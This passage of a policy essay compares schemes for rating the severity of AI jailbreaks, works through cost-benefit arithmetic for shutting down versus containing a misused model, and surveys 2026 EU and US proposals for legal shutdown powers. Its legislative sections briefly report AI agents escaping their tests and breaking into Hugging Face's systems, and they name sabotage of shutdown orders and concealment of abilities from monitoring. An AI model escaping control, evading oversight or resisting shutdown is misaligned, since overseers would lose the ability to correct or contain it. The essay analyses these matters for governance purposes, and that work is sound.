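Anthropic calls CJS logarithmic in spirit, like earthquake scales, but raters add up points to get the level. Adding points is consistent with a logarithmic scale if every point, on every axis, multiplies the danger by about the same factor.

A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has the same sum, 4, as one that scores 1 on all four. If each point triples the danger, both are 81 times as dangerous as a jailbreak that scores 0 on every axis, and they deserve the same level.

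But suppose each point of capability gain multiplies the danger by ten, while each point on any other axis only doubles it. The first jailbreak is then 10,000 times as dangerous as the baseline and the second only 80 times, yet their sums are the same. Anthropic does not explain why a point should count equally on each axis. Nobody has measured these multipliers, and they probably vary with the kind of attack. The number of people who can use a jailbreak may matter most for routine malware, whereas one capable user may be enough for an attack on a power grid.

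Anthropic's rule on judgment lets raters correct this error only by raising a level, as they could for the secret, expert-level jailbreak. But if a public prompt gives slight help with many simple tasks, its high scores for breadth, ease and discoverability could add up to a worrying level that raters may not lower. The Forum's ceiling is a better solution if it applies at every score, not just at zero, because a small capability gain would then always limit the final rating.

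Anthropic's rule can still be defended on the grounds that a company under commercial pressure is more likely to want a rating lowered than raised, and a minimum makes that harder. A few overrated jailbreaks may be acceptable if the response to a high rating does not itself cause much harm.

### Harms outside the scales

CJS and the Forum's framework cover only cyberattacks. Anthropic excludes theft from cryptocurrency wallets, techniques that reveal a model's hidden instructions, and fraud and scams that involve no malware. Much of the misuse described earlier, including the fake dating agency and the sexualised images made with Grok, would have had no rating on either scale. Jailbreaks for biological weapons would also be out of scope, though Anthropic's classifiers have to stop them too.

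CNAS's axes can cover these cases because they apply to any dangerous material, but extending the numerical scales would take more work. Capability gain is a poor measure for intimate images, since image editors could produce fakes long before Grok. The harm came largely from how many people could now make them in seconds. For pathogens, the number of people able to cause harm is a poor guide to the danger, because a narrow jailbreak that one person discovers could be enough for a catastrophe.

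Even within cybersecurity, a score for a jailbreak technique leaves out where it is used. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the same jailbreak of a model that has autonomous access to a company's production systems. The second can do far more damage, but both would get the same score. CVSS scores also leave out such differences unless businesses adjust them to their own circumstances. Resilient Cyber observes that most never did and expects the same with jailbreaks.

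The scales also do not record whether anyone has used the jailbreak to cause harm. In software security, research found that choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, according to Resilient Cyber. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System therefore uses more than 1,400 kinds of data to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework that considers more factors.

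These proposals include no comparable prediction for jailbreaks. Discoverability and diffusion are only partial substitutes, because a technique can be public for months without any criminals using it. A provider may be better able than a software company to detect such use, since it can search its own records for people using the technique. But it cannot see what happens on open models, and its monitoring may also have missed a jailbreak that got past its classifiers.

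### Companies rating their own models

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else and has the strongest interest in a low rating. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale controlled by AI companies will raise the same doubts as software vendors' scores of their own flaws, though it notes that some vendors already score their own. The stop at zero capability gain makes the problem worse, because a company need not dispute every axis if it can persuade others that attackers gain nothing new.

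Severity ratings can also give researchers a reason to publish jailbreaks. A privately reported jailbreak may be rated lower because few people know about it. If the developer then postpones the repair, the researcher can raise the rating by publishing the technique. The developer could reduce this temptation by setting repair deadlines as though the technique were about to become public.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent organization to maintain the scale and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which also covers weaknesses such as tampering with a model's training data and had reached version 0.8 by July. The suggestion comes from a founding member of AIVSS. The founders also include representatives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, NIST and the NSA, so moving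 the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

Resilient Cyber also worried that each company and regulator would invent its own scale, a problem the Forum's framework addresses. Many companies and testing organizations already have one, and even two similar scales can cause confusion. Both CJS and the Forum's framework use "critical" for their highest rating but define the scores beneath it differently. OpenAI uses "critical" to describe a model's ability, whether or not anyone has jailbroken the model. A government official who hears that a company has a "critical" cyber problem would need to ask which meaning the company intends.

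A shared scale doesn't by itself make ratings independent. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA rate jailbreaks, which could test several companies' models without a commercial interest in the result. For outsiders to trust official ratings more than company ones, the agencies will have to publish more than they did about Fable 5, including at least the score on each axis and the tools they used for comparison. They can publish these details without revealing the jailbreak.

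## From a severity rating to a response

A developer that has rated a jailbreak "critical" still has to decide what to do about it. Anthropic's July draft of CJS does not link any of its five levels to a shutdown, a repair deadline or any other measure. It comes closest when it lists, among the grounds for raising a level, an output severe enough to require a response by itself, but it does not specify that response. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a response only for the bottom of the Jailbreak Rating Framework's scale, where the developer relies on its usual policies.

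Anthropic and the Forum may have had good reason to leave this out. If a certain severity level triggered an automatic shutdown, developers would have an even stronger incentive to rate jailbreaks of their own models below it.

Microsoft has an older kind of scale, with four severity classes for security flaws in AI systems: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. The class depends on what an attacker could do to the system or its users. In a prompt injection, for example, the model obeys instructions contained in text from an untrusted source, such as an incoming email. If this lets an attacker steal another user's data, the flaw is Critical if the user doesn't have to click anything and Important if they do. A flaw that only lets an attacker work out that a particular public record was in the model's training data is Low.

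Microsoft's security staff use the classes to sort reports, and the company says it responds with security updates and guidance. None of the classes leads to withdrawing a service.

Most misuse has no severity class. Microsoft lists dangerous content separately and treats a report about it only as in or out of scope for investigation. The list includes weapons information that is not readily available to the public, and help that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to do harm. A jailbreak that produced new instructions for a nerve agent could therefore be in scope but unrated, while a flaw that exposed a stranger's calendar could be rated Critical. Microsoft says this part of its policy is still developing.

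### Responses that grow with the risk

CNAS lists responses a government could choose from after assessing a jailbreak. As a general rule, it calls for a stronger and faster response when the risk is higher.

The mildest response is to patch the jailbreak, as Anthropic did when it trained a classifier to block "fix this code". A patch may be enough if only one research team knows the technique and attackers would struggle to find a substitute. If attackers can search for new prompts automatically, they may soon replace the blocked one. The developer then needs a broader fix, such as checking requests and answers together, so that a whole family of jailbreaks fails. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and to consider this in later decisions.

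A stronger response is to restrict access to users whose identity the developer has verified. Anthropic expects to do something similar for penetration testing, in which organizations have specialists attack their own systems to find weaknesses. It intends Fable 5 to block this work until the company can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. A verified user could still misuse the model, but the developer would know whom to ban or report.

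Cutting off public access is the strongest measure on CNAS's list. Approved organizations could still use the model, as some could with Mythos 5 after 26 June, so it need not be a full shutdown.

The government can also leave the model alone and harden the likely targets. If a jailbreak lets many more people attack water companies, for instance, officials can help those companies secure their systems. This may take longer than blocking a prompt, but it also protects the companies from attackers who use a different model.

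CNAS does not specify which scores call for which response. It wants the assessment to inform officials' decisions without determining them. Officials can therefore consider circumstances that the four axes omit, but a developer could not predict from a rating whether officials would ask for a patch or for an end to public access.

### Decision trees in software security

CVSS gives a software flaw a severity score, and each organization has to decide how to respond to it. With a decision tree, an organization answers a series of questions, and its answers lead to an action. The questions in the tree from CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* cover whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, what its technical impact is, and whether attackers can automate the attack. They also cover how much organizations depend on the affected software for essential work and how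 an attack could affect public well-being.

SecurityWeek describes the four possible outcomes:

- **Track:** the organization repairs the flaw on its normal schedule.
- **Track\*:** it keeps the normal schedule but may need to watch the flaw more closely.
- **Attend:** supervisors become involved, and the repair comes sooner than normal.
- **Act:** senior leaders become involved too, and the repair comes as soon as possible.

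Even "Act" leaves part of the response undecided. CISA expects the organization to seek information or help and to notify people inside or outside it. Typically, internal groups then meet to agree on the overall response.

CISA's June 2026 directive to federal civilian agencies uses a shorter tree. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* describes the tree's four questions, each of which has two possible answers. The questions are whether the flaw is on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how great the technical impact is. The 16 combinations of answers lead to four repair timelines.

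HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports that the shortest deadline for repairing a flaw is three days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies can leave some low-risk flaws until a system's next major upgrade. When they repair the most serious flaws, they must also check whether attackers have already used them, because a repair rarely removes an intruder. A similar check would be useful after a jailbreak.

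CISA (2026) announced the directive on 10 June, two days before the government's order against Fable 5. The directive gave federal agencies at least three days to fix their most dangerous software flaws, while the order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models. The comparison is imperfect because agencies often install a fix that the software's maker has already written, and attackers can copy a jailbreak prompt immediately. Still, it suggests that the government handled the jailbreak very differently from how it routinely handles software flaws.

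A similar tree could have narrowed the Fable 5 dispute. Nobody had publicly reported an attack using Amazon's technique, and Fable 5 was open to the public, so two of the four answers were fairly clear. Amazon's test involved manual steps, which was some evidence that the technique would not be easy to automate. The tree could not have settled the main disagreement, which was about the technical impact, but anyone who disputed the outcome would have had to say which answer they disagreed with.

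Different decisions can also have different trees. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* includes one example tree for deciding whether to act on a report and another for deciding whether to publish information about the flaw. For jailbreaks, a developer could use one tree to schedule repairs and a government another to decide whether to restrict access. Resilient Cyber reports that AIVSS, the scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, already incorporates SSVC's method. It also cautions that SSVC depends on data that remain incomplete.

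Before using CISA's tree to decide on a shutdown, a provider would have to add questions about what users would lose and whether a narrower measure would stop the misuse. CISA's *SSVC Calculator* classes software as "essential" if it directly provides a capability that at least one organization needs for its mission, and in SSVC greater dependence makes a repair more urgent. A repair usually leaves people with working software, but a shutdown takes the service away, so dependence is also a reason to keep an AI service running.

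### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can combine these questions. The numbers below are assumptions chosen for illustration and do not describe a real service.

Let H be the expected harm, in dollars per day, from misuse of a service without safeguards. Let c be the share of this harm that containment blocks, and let s be the share of attackers who would succeed with another service if they could not use this one.

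Under containment, attackers who get past the safeguards cause H(1 − c) of harm. Some of the blocked attackers succeed elsewhere and cause another Hcs. After a shutdown, all the attackers have to go elsewhere, and they cause Hs. The difference between the two responses is:

H(1 − c) + Hcs − Hs = H(1 − c)(1 − s)

The provider should compare how much more harm a shutdown would avert each day than containment would, and how much more value users would lose. The provider's lost revenue is a poor substitute for users' losses, because a service can be worth much more to a customer than its price.

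Suppose H is $10 million a day and the extra lost value is $1 million a day. If containment blocks 99% of the harm and half the attackers would succeed elsewhere, a shutdown averts an additional $10 million × 0.01 × 0.5, or $50,000 a day. Users would lose far more than that, so the provider should contain the misuse. If containment blocks only half the harm and no attacker would succeed elsewhere, a shutdown averts another $5 million a day, and the provider should shut the service down.

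The harm without safeguards is the same in both cases, so a rating based on H alone could not distinguish them. CJS and the Jailbreak Rating Framework also reflect part of s, because their scores for capability gain are lower when other tools can do the same work. But neither scale measures how well containment works or what users would lose in a shutdown.

The table shows how much harm containment has to block to match a shutdown, given the same H and the same lost value. If containment blocks more than that, it is the better choice.

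| Attackers who would succeed elsewhere | Harm that containment must block |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 0% |

If more than 90% of attackers would succeed elsewhere, a shutdown does more harm than it prevents, even if containment blocks nothing. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that the overall security of advanced models depends greatly on the weakest ones attackers can reach.

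The value of s also depends on the task. It was close to 1 for the flaws in Amazon's report, which weaker models could also find, but it would be much lower for the Mythos-level abilities that worried officials.

### Where the sum fails

The calculation depends on probabilities that may be unknown. For a rare catastrophe, H is the damage multiplied by its very small daily probability. Suppose an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage and experts put its daily probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. H is then between $10 million and $1 billion. If containment blocks 99% of the harm and half the attackers would succeed elsewhere, a shutdown prevents between $50,000 and $5 million more harm per day than containment. If shutting down loses $1 million of value per day, containment is better at the low end of that range and shutdown at the high end. The range is still useful, because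 the provider can act with more confidence when the same response is better at both ends.

A provider can also easily use the wrong figure for c. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier is the share of attempts blocked, but c is the share of harm prevented. An attacker who can try 70 times, with an independent 1% chance of success each time, will get through at least once about half the time. If one success is enough to cause the full harm and the provider does not ban the attacker first, containment prevents only about half the harm. In the first case above, the additional harm averted by a shutdown then rises from $50,000 to about $2.5 million a day, which reverses the decision.

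The calculation is least suitable for irreversible mass harm. It assigns the same expected cost to thousands of small frauds totalling $10 million a day as to a daily one-in-100,000 chance of a trillion-dollar pandemic. Banks can refund some fraud victims, but nobody can undo deaths from a pandemic. For harms like this, a provider could reasonably set a maximum acceptable probability and shut down the service above it, even if the expected costs favoured containment. Someone would still have to choose that maximum and estimate whether the probability had exceeded it.

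The time needed for a fix matters too, because the calculation covers only one day. In the second case, suppose engineers need three days to improve containment from 50% to 99%. Shutting down for those three days has a net benefit of $4 million per day, or $12 million in total. After that, a shutdown would avert only $100,000 more harm per day than the improved containment, so the provider should restore the service. xAI's clause on temporary shutdown suits this kind of situation.

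But some costs of a shutdown do not depend on its length. Customers may have to repair their products, and some may move to a competitor permanently. If these costs came to $20 million, the three-day shutdown would do more harm than good. The shutdown would have to save $4 million a day for more than five days to be justified. The daily figures can also change in the meantime, for example if the jailbreak spreads or customers' temporary replacements stop working.

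Critical services need separate treatment because an average loss can hide a few very large ones. In a shutdown, most users might lose an hour's work while a hospital loses a system it needs for emergency patients. An allowlist could let the hospital keep its access.

A provider usually has more than two options, as the allowlist shows. In the second case, suppose it could require every user to verify their identity, which would block 95% of the harm and cost users an extra $200,000 a day. With $500,000 of remaining harm, the total cost would be $700,000 a day, less than the $1 million cost of a shutdown and much less than the $5 million of harm under the original containment. Shutdown is therefore the right choice in that case only if the provider has no such intermediate measure or cannot introduce it in time. A least-restrictive-measure rule would make this condition law.

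## August to December 2026: legal powers to order a shutdown

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. That power is subject to a version of the least-restrictive-measure rule, under which the EU's courts expect an EU authority to choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures. Members of Congress, a panel in California and Anthropic have proposed comparable powers for the United States, but none was law at the start of December.

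### The power in force in Europe

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission make three kinds of request to the provider of a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to meet its basic duties under the Act, such as documenting the model. It can ask for measures to reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

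The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its preamble mentions deliberate misuse as one source of these risks. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so the Commission could act on a dangerous jailbreak before anyone had used it.

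For a hosted model, a recall would end access for users in the EU. People elsewhere could keep using it, so even the Commission's strongest measure might amount to regional containment, like Italy's restriction of ChatGPT in 2023.

Article 93 makes a serious and substantiated concern a condition for requesting safeguards but not for withdrawal or recall, so on a literal reading the Commission needs less evidence for the harsher measure. The principle of the least burdensome measure probably prevents this, because the Commission would have to explain why better safeguards were not enough.

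Before it makes a request, the Commission can demand information from the provider and have its AI Office evaluate the model. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation. The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers adequate commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 93 has no deadlines for these steps and no separate procedure for emergencies. It is therefore better suited to cases where a provider leaves a known weakness unrepaired for months than to cases where a jailbreak spreads overnight.

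### Laws written for runaway agents

The American proposals respond mainly to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to that disclosure in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

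Other proposals followed the same incidents. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on model containment to a bill already before the House. In that debate, "containment" generally means keeping a model from escaping, not limiting what its users can do. On 16 September, a coalition told senators that the summer's incidents called for binding government standards, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). That month, Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, ordered California's agencies to recommend how to require a kill switch. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic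 escaped their tests.

A law designed for runaway agents can cover misuse poorly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents including "unintended conduct" that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They would also have to report sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment of an ability from monitoring, and loss of control. A criminal who uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital intends the result, so the attack would count only if "unintended" refers to the developer's intentions.

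The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, in a system offered to third parties. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

The bill would nevertheless give the Department of Homeland Security broad power to shut down or slow models that the government deems too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A company would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from answering, to cut off its users and to shut it down completely. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day. Slowing a model would give officials an option short of shutdown, but it has the same weakness as a rate limit.

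### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wants a much narrower power. Under a draft it has shared with members of Congress, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in SB 53. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

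Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to report it. Commerce would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, which relays Politico's reporting.

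No other federal agency could suspend a model, but it is less clear whether a state could. Baker Botts describes the ban as covering federal agencies, while Tom's Hardware summarizes it as covering every other department, agency or officer in the country. If Tom's Hardware is right, California could not create its own shutdown power.

In June, Anthropic (2026) set out the ideas behind the bill in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework leaves enforcement more open than the bill does, giving lawmakers a range of options. An agency could fine a developer, stop it from deploying further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, require it to restrict access to a model already in use "as needed to reduce catastrophic risks". That wording leaves room for measures such as identity checks.

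The framework also suggests ways to limit the agency. One would allow officials to act only if the developer had failed to complete the required reports and evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked independence, time or access, or if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Officials could not act on their own assessment of a model's danger. Another would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

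Anthropic has an interest in these limits because Commerce ordered it, without a court's approval, to restrict two models. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl report that the company objected to an ongoing injunction power for Commerce in a Senate bill, and that the objection helped delay an agreement. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, so the draft's court process may be a narrower version of the power that Anthropic resisted. Newsquawk's second-hand account gives no details of the disputed clause.

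### The FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, covers oversight of advanced models. It includes an emergency authority, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) uses SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk but changes what they apply to.

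For misuse, the FRONTIER Act's most important improvement on California's SB 53 is that the bill adds cyber weapons to the listed weapons. Its definition could therefore cover a gang that directs its own attack on hospitals using software a model wrote, which SB 53 appears not to cover.

To count as a catastrophic risk under the bill, the model's help must not be "publicly available". The bill also excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT). A model that repeats a textbook's explanation of an attack therefore does not create a catastrophic risk, but the exclusion does not apply if only a rival's chatbot explains the attack. A developer could not use another company's poor safeguards to excuse its own under this provision, though it might still argue that help from a rival's model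 is "publicly available".

The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the harm would take years to arrive, so officials could call nearly any existing catastrophic risk imminent. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but the definition does not require it to.

Routine assessments under the bill would weigh the likelihood and size of a model's benefits against those of its catastrophic risk. This resembles the previous section's comparison of averted harm with lost value, but it concerns whether a model is acceptable at all. A model could pass because its benefits are very large, even if a safeguard with little downside would remove most of the danger.

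On 19 November, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised version of the bill that would preserve stricter state laws, but the revised text had not appeared a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may advance the bill without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

Also on 19 November, three House members from both parties released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. One of them, Sara Jacobs, promised "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The bill would also provide due process and let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

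### California's recommendations

On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from a four-member panel of experts on technology and its governance. His announcement, reproduced by Random Lengths News, proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to develop shutdown procedures for their models and have them verified.

According to CalMatters, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This condition would favour containment in practice, because a developer could avoid an order by promptly blocking a jailbreak or restricting its model to verified customers, as long as the state accepted the measure as adequate.

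The panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows. Otherwise officials might first learn of an emergency from the news or from another company, as they did with Fable 5.

California may act before Congress. Its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's support for independent evaluation, but its published comment did not address the shutdown power.

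### Who decides, how fast, and when it ends

The table compares the European power with four American proposals. The FRONTIER Act is missing because its sponsors are rewriting it.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What comes before an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The European Commission | Usually an evaluation; perhaps a dialogue with the provider |
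| Anthropic's draft bill | A near-term risk above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from three sources | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A report from an evaluator and evidence in court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The government deems a model too dangerous | Homeland Security | Consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials |
| California's recommendations | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain a dangerous system | State officials | The company's refusal |
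| SAFE AI Act outline | "A serious and immediate danger" | The federal government | The sponsors promise due process |

An official who can act alone is faster than one who needs a judge, but federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases. The longer delay in Anthropic's draft could come before a case reaches court, because an evaluator may take up to 72 hours to report a risk. The June framework would address this delay by letting the agency impose a provisional measure when catastrophe is imminent. The measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Published summaries of the draft bill do not mention such a measure.

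Of these proposals, the framework's provisional measure also has the clearest rule for ending an order: the government must justify a shutdown to keep it in place. The Commission's power has no time limit, though a provider can end a case by making binding commitments. California did not explain in its announcement how the state would lift an order. The June controls on Fable 5 had the same weakness, since they lasted until Lutnick was satisfied.

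A shutdown order must also be possible to carry out. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues argue that current proposals establish who may stop a system but neglect how to stop it. They conclude that US authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system, and that backup generators might keep it running anyway. Misuse of a hosted service is easier to stop because the provider is known and an official can order it to act. A shutdown is again difficult if copies of the model run on computers that the developer does not control.

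### The Fable 5 jailbreak under each trigger

Amazon's finding is a good test case because its severity was disputed, nobody had publicly reported an attack, and the government wanted the model offline within hours.

Under Article 93, the Commission could have opened an evaluation of Fable 5, but it would have struggled to justify a recall on the first evening. It would have had to explain why a narrower measure, such as sending security-related coding requests to Opus 4.8, was not enough.

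Anthropic's draft would probably have prevented the June order, because flaws that weaker models could also find are poor evidence of an imminent billion-dollar attack. To persuade a judge that the technique exposed anything worse, officials would have needed a test on harder code, and the public dispute included no such test.

Even if the finding had been serious, the draft's process might also not have covered it, because Amazon was neither the government's evaluator nor Anthropic's. If the bill keeps the framework's rule that officials may not act on their own assessment, Commerce would have had to wait for an evaluator to confirm the danger. Outsiders often discover jailbreaks after release, so a rule built around scheduled evaluations needs a way to include their reports.

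Under the FRONTIER Act's July definition, the exclusion would have covered the publicly known flaws in Amazon's report, since anyone could read about them without a model. The planted flaws were new, but they existed only in the researchers' own test programs and threatened no one. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would have carried less weight than in the company's own argument, because both are foundation models. To show a catastrophic risk, officials would still have had to connect the technique to harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

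The AI Kill Switch Act applies only if an operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old, so the Act would not cover this newest and least tested model unless Homeland Security treated successive Claude models as one system. If it did, the department might have ordered a shutdown simply because it considered Fable 5 too dangerous.

Whether California's condition was met would have depended on what Anthropic refused to do, which the two sides describe differently. If Anthropic was working on a repair but declined to take Fable 5 offline in the meantime, state officials would have had to decide whether an unfinished repair counted as containment.

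Either side in the dispute over the jailbreak's severity could have relied on the SAFE AI Act's phrase "a serious and immediate danger". The result would therefore depend on the evidence and review that the unfinished bill requires.

On the public evidence, the June shutdown fails the numerical tests, and it is unclear whether it passes the others. The government may have had stronger evidence that it did not publish. A duty to show that evidence to a judge in private would have helped distinguish a real emergency from a weak case, whichever trigger applied.

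### A number or a judgement

The best argument for putting a figure on the minimum level of harm is that companies and courts can check an order against it. After the June order, a bipartisan group of House members asked whether Anthropic's rivals should expect similar treatment. Duncan (2026) reported their letter in *The Washington Post* and noted that the government had not officially explained the restrictions. With a minimum in place, Commerce would at least have had to explain what it expected to happen. A minimum would also make it harder for officials to punish a company for its attitude or an unrelated dispute.

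But a figure of this kind sets only how large the possible harm must be, not how likely. Suppose two experts agree that a jailbreak could lead to a $1 billion attack on a port. One puts the probability at 1% over the next week and the other at 0.1%. The expected damage is about $1.4 million a day by the first estimate and about $140,000 by the second. If a shutdown would cost users $1 million a day and prevent all of the harm, it is worthwhile only if the first expert is right. Both experts could call the attack "foreseeable", so a judge would still have to decide what probability is enough. A bill could reduce this uncertainty by also setting a minimum probability, although nobody can yet estimate such probabilities with much confidence.

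Supporters of a high bar can also argue that an order that interrupts hospitals and thousands of businesses should need a very good reason. This argument is persuasive for a full shutdown but much less so for milder measures. O'Brien and colleagues recommended a low bar for mild responses and a high one for shutdown, but Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, has a single bar for blocking a model's release or use. If that bar also governs partial restrictions, the government could not order an identity check for a danger that might cause $900 million of damage.

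Baker Botts observes that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Critics could argue from this that the threshold is too high, and advocates quoted by Jefferson Public Radio make a similar complaint about SB 53's reporting rule. This is weaker evidence against Anthropic's draft, because the draft requires only a risk of such harm. Governments should also rarely use a power meant for catastrophes.

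The case for a judgement standard is strongest when the danger is new. Legislators in 2026 chose biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control because these seemed the most likely catastrophes. If unforeseen misuse fits none of the three, officials with a broader standard could still respond. Sexualised images made with Grok harmed many people without approaching either figure, and scams that take small sums from thousands of victims do the same. An official empowered to stop "serious" danger might be able to act in such cases.

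xAI dealt with the images by restricting one feature, and providers usually dealt with scams by banning accounts. Ordinary laws on privacy, fraud and online safety can require those measures, so these cases are not enough reason to let this official shut down an AI service. The catastrophic threshold leaves a real gap only where misuse is grave, no narrower measure works and no other law lets a government intervene.

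A broad standard also leaves more room for error or abuse. A developer cannot tell in advance what "too dangerous" means, and an official who fears blame for an attack may prefer to stop a model when in doubt. Requiring officials to give reasons, consider narrower measures and submit to court review can reduce this problem. The coalition behind the September letter wants the government to set the standards because it does not trust companies to do so, but judges could still check how officials apply them.

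On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent safety tests with government authority to block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). This power sounds wider than the one in his company's earlier draft. He called the proposal an early outline, so it is too soon to tell whether Anthropic would accept a lower threshold.

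Any federal version will be hard to pass. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump opposes binding rules. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, but sees signs that kill switches might attract majorities that large. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends. The need for Republican votes could favour a narrow trigger, since Senator Ted Cruz has spoken of common ground specifically on "catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

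A time limit on shutdown orders would make the choice between a numerical threshold and officials' judgement less important. Officials could order a shutdown under a broad standard for a few days while experts test the jailbreak, but would then have to meet a stricter standard in court. Under a seven-day limit, Commerce would have had to defend its June order by 19 June. Fable 5 stayed offline for another 11 days after that date, and no court ever examined whether the jailbreak justified the shutdown.

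## What publishing a shutdown threshold risks and gains

A shutdown threshold written into law is public, so attackers can read it too. A company can keep its own threshold secret, and even under SB 53 it could try to redact the figure from its framework. Whether secrecy is wise depends on what people would do if they knew the threshold. There is little direct evidence from AI, because nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risks, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Banks and stock exchanges, however, have worked with public thresholds for decades.

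### Staying below the line

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Some customers avoid the report by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, a crime called structuring. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, describes a man who told a teller he thought banks filed the form only for amounts over $10,000. The teller replied that it applied from $10,000 up. After that, his deposits ranged from $9,000 to $9,900 and came to more than $540,000.

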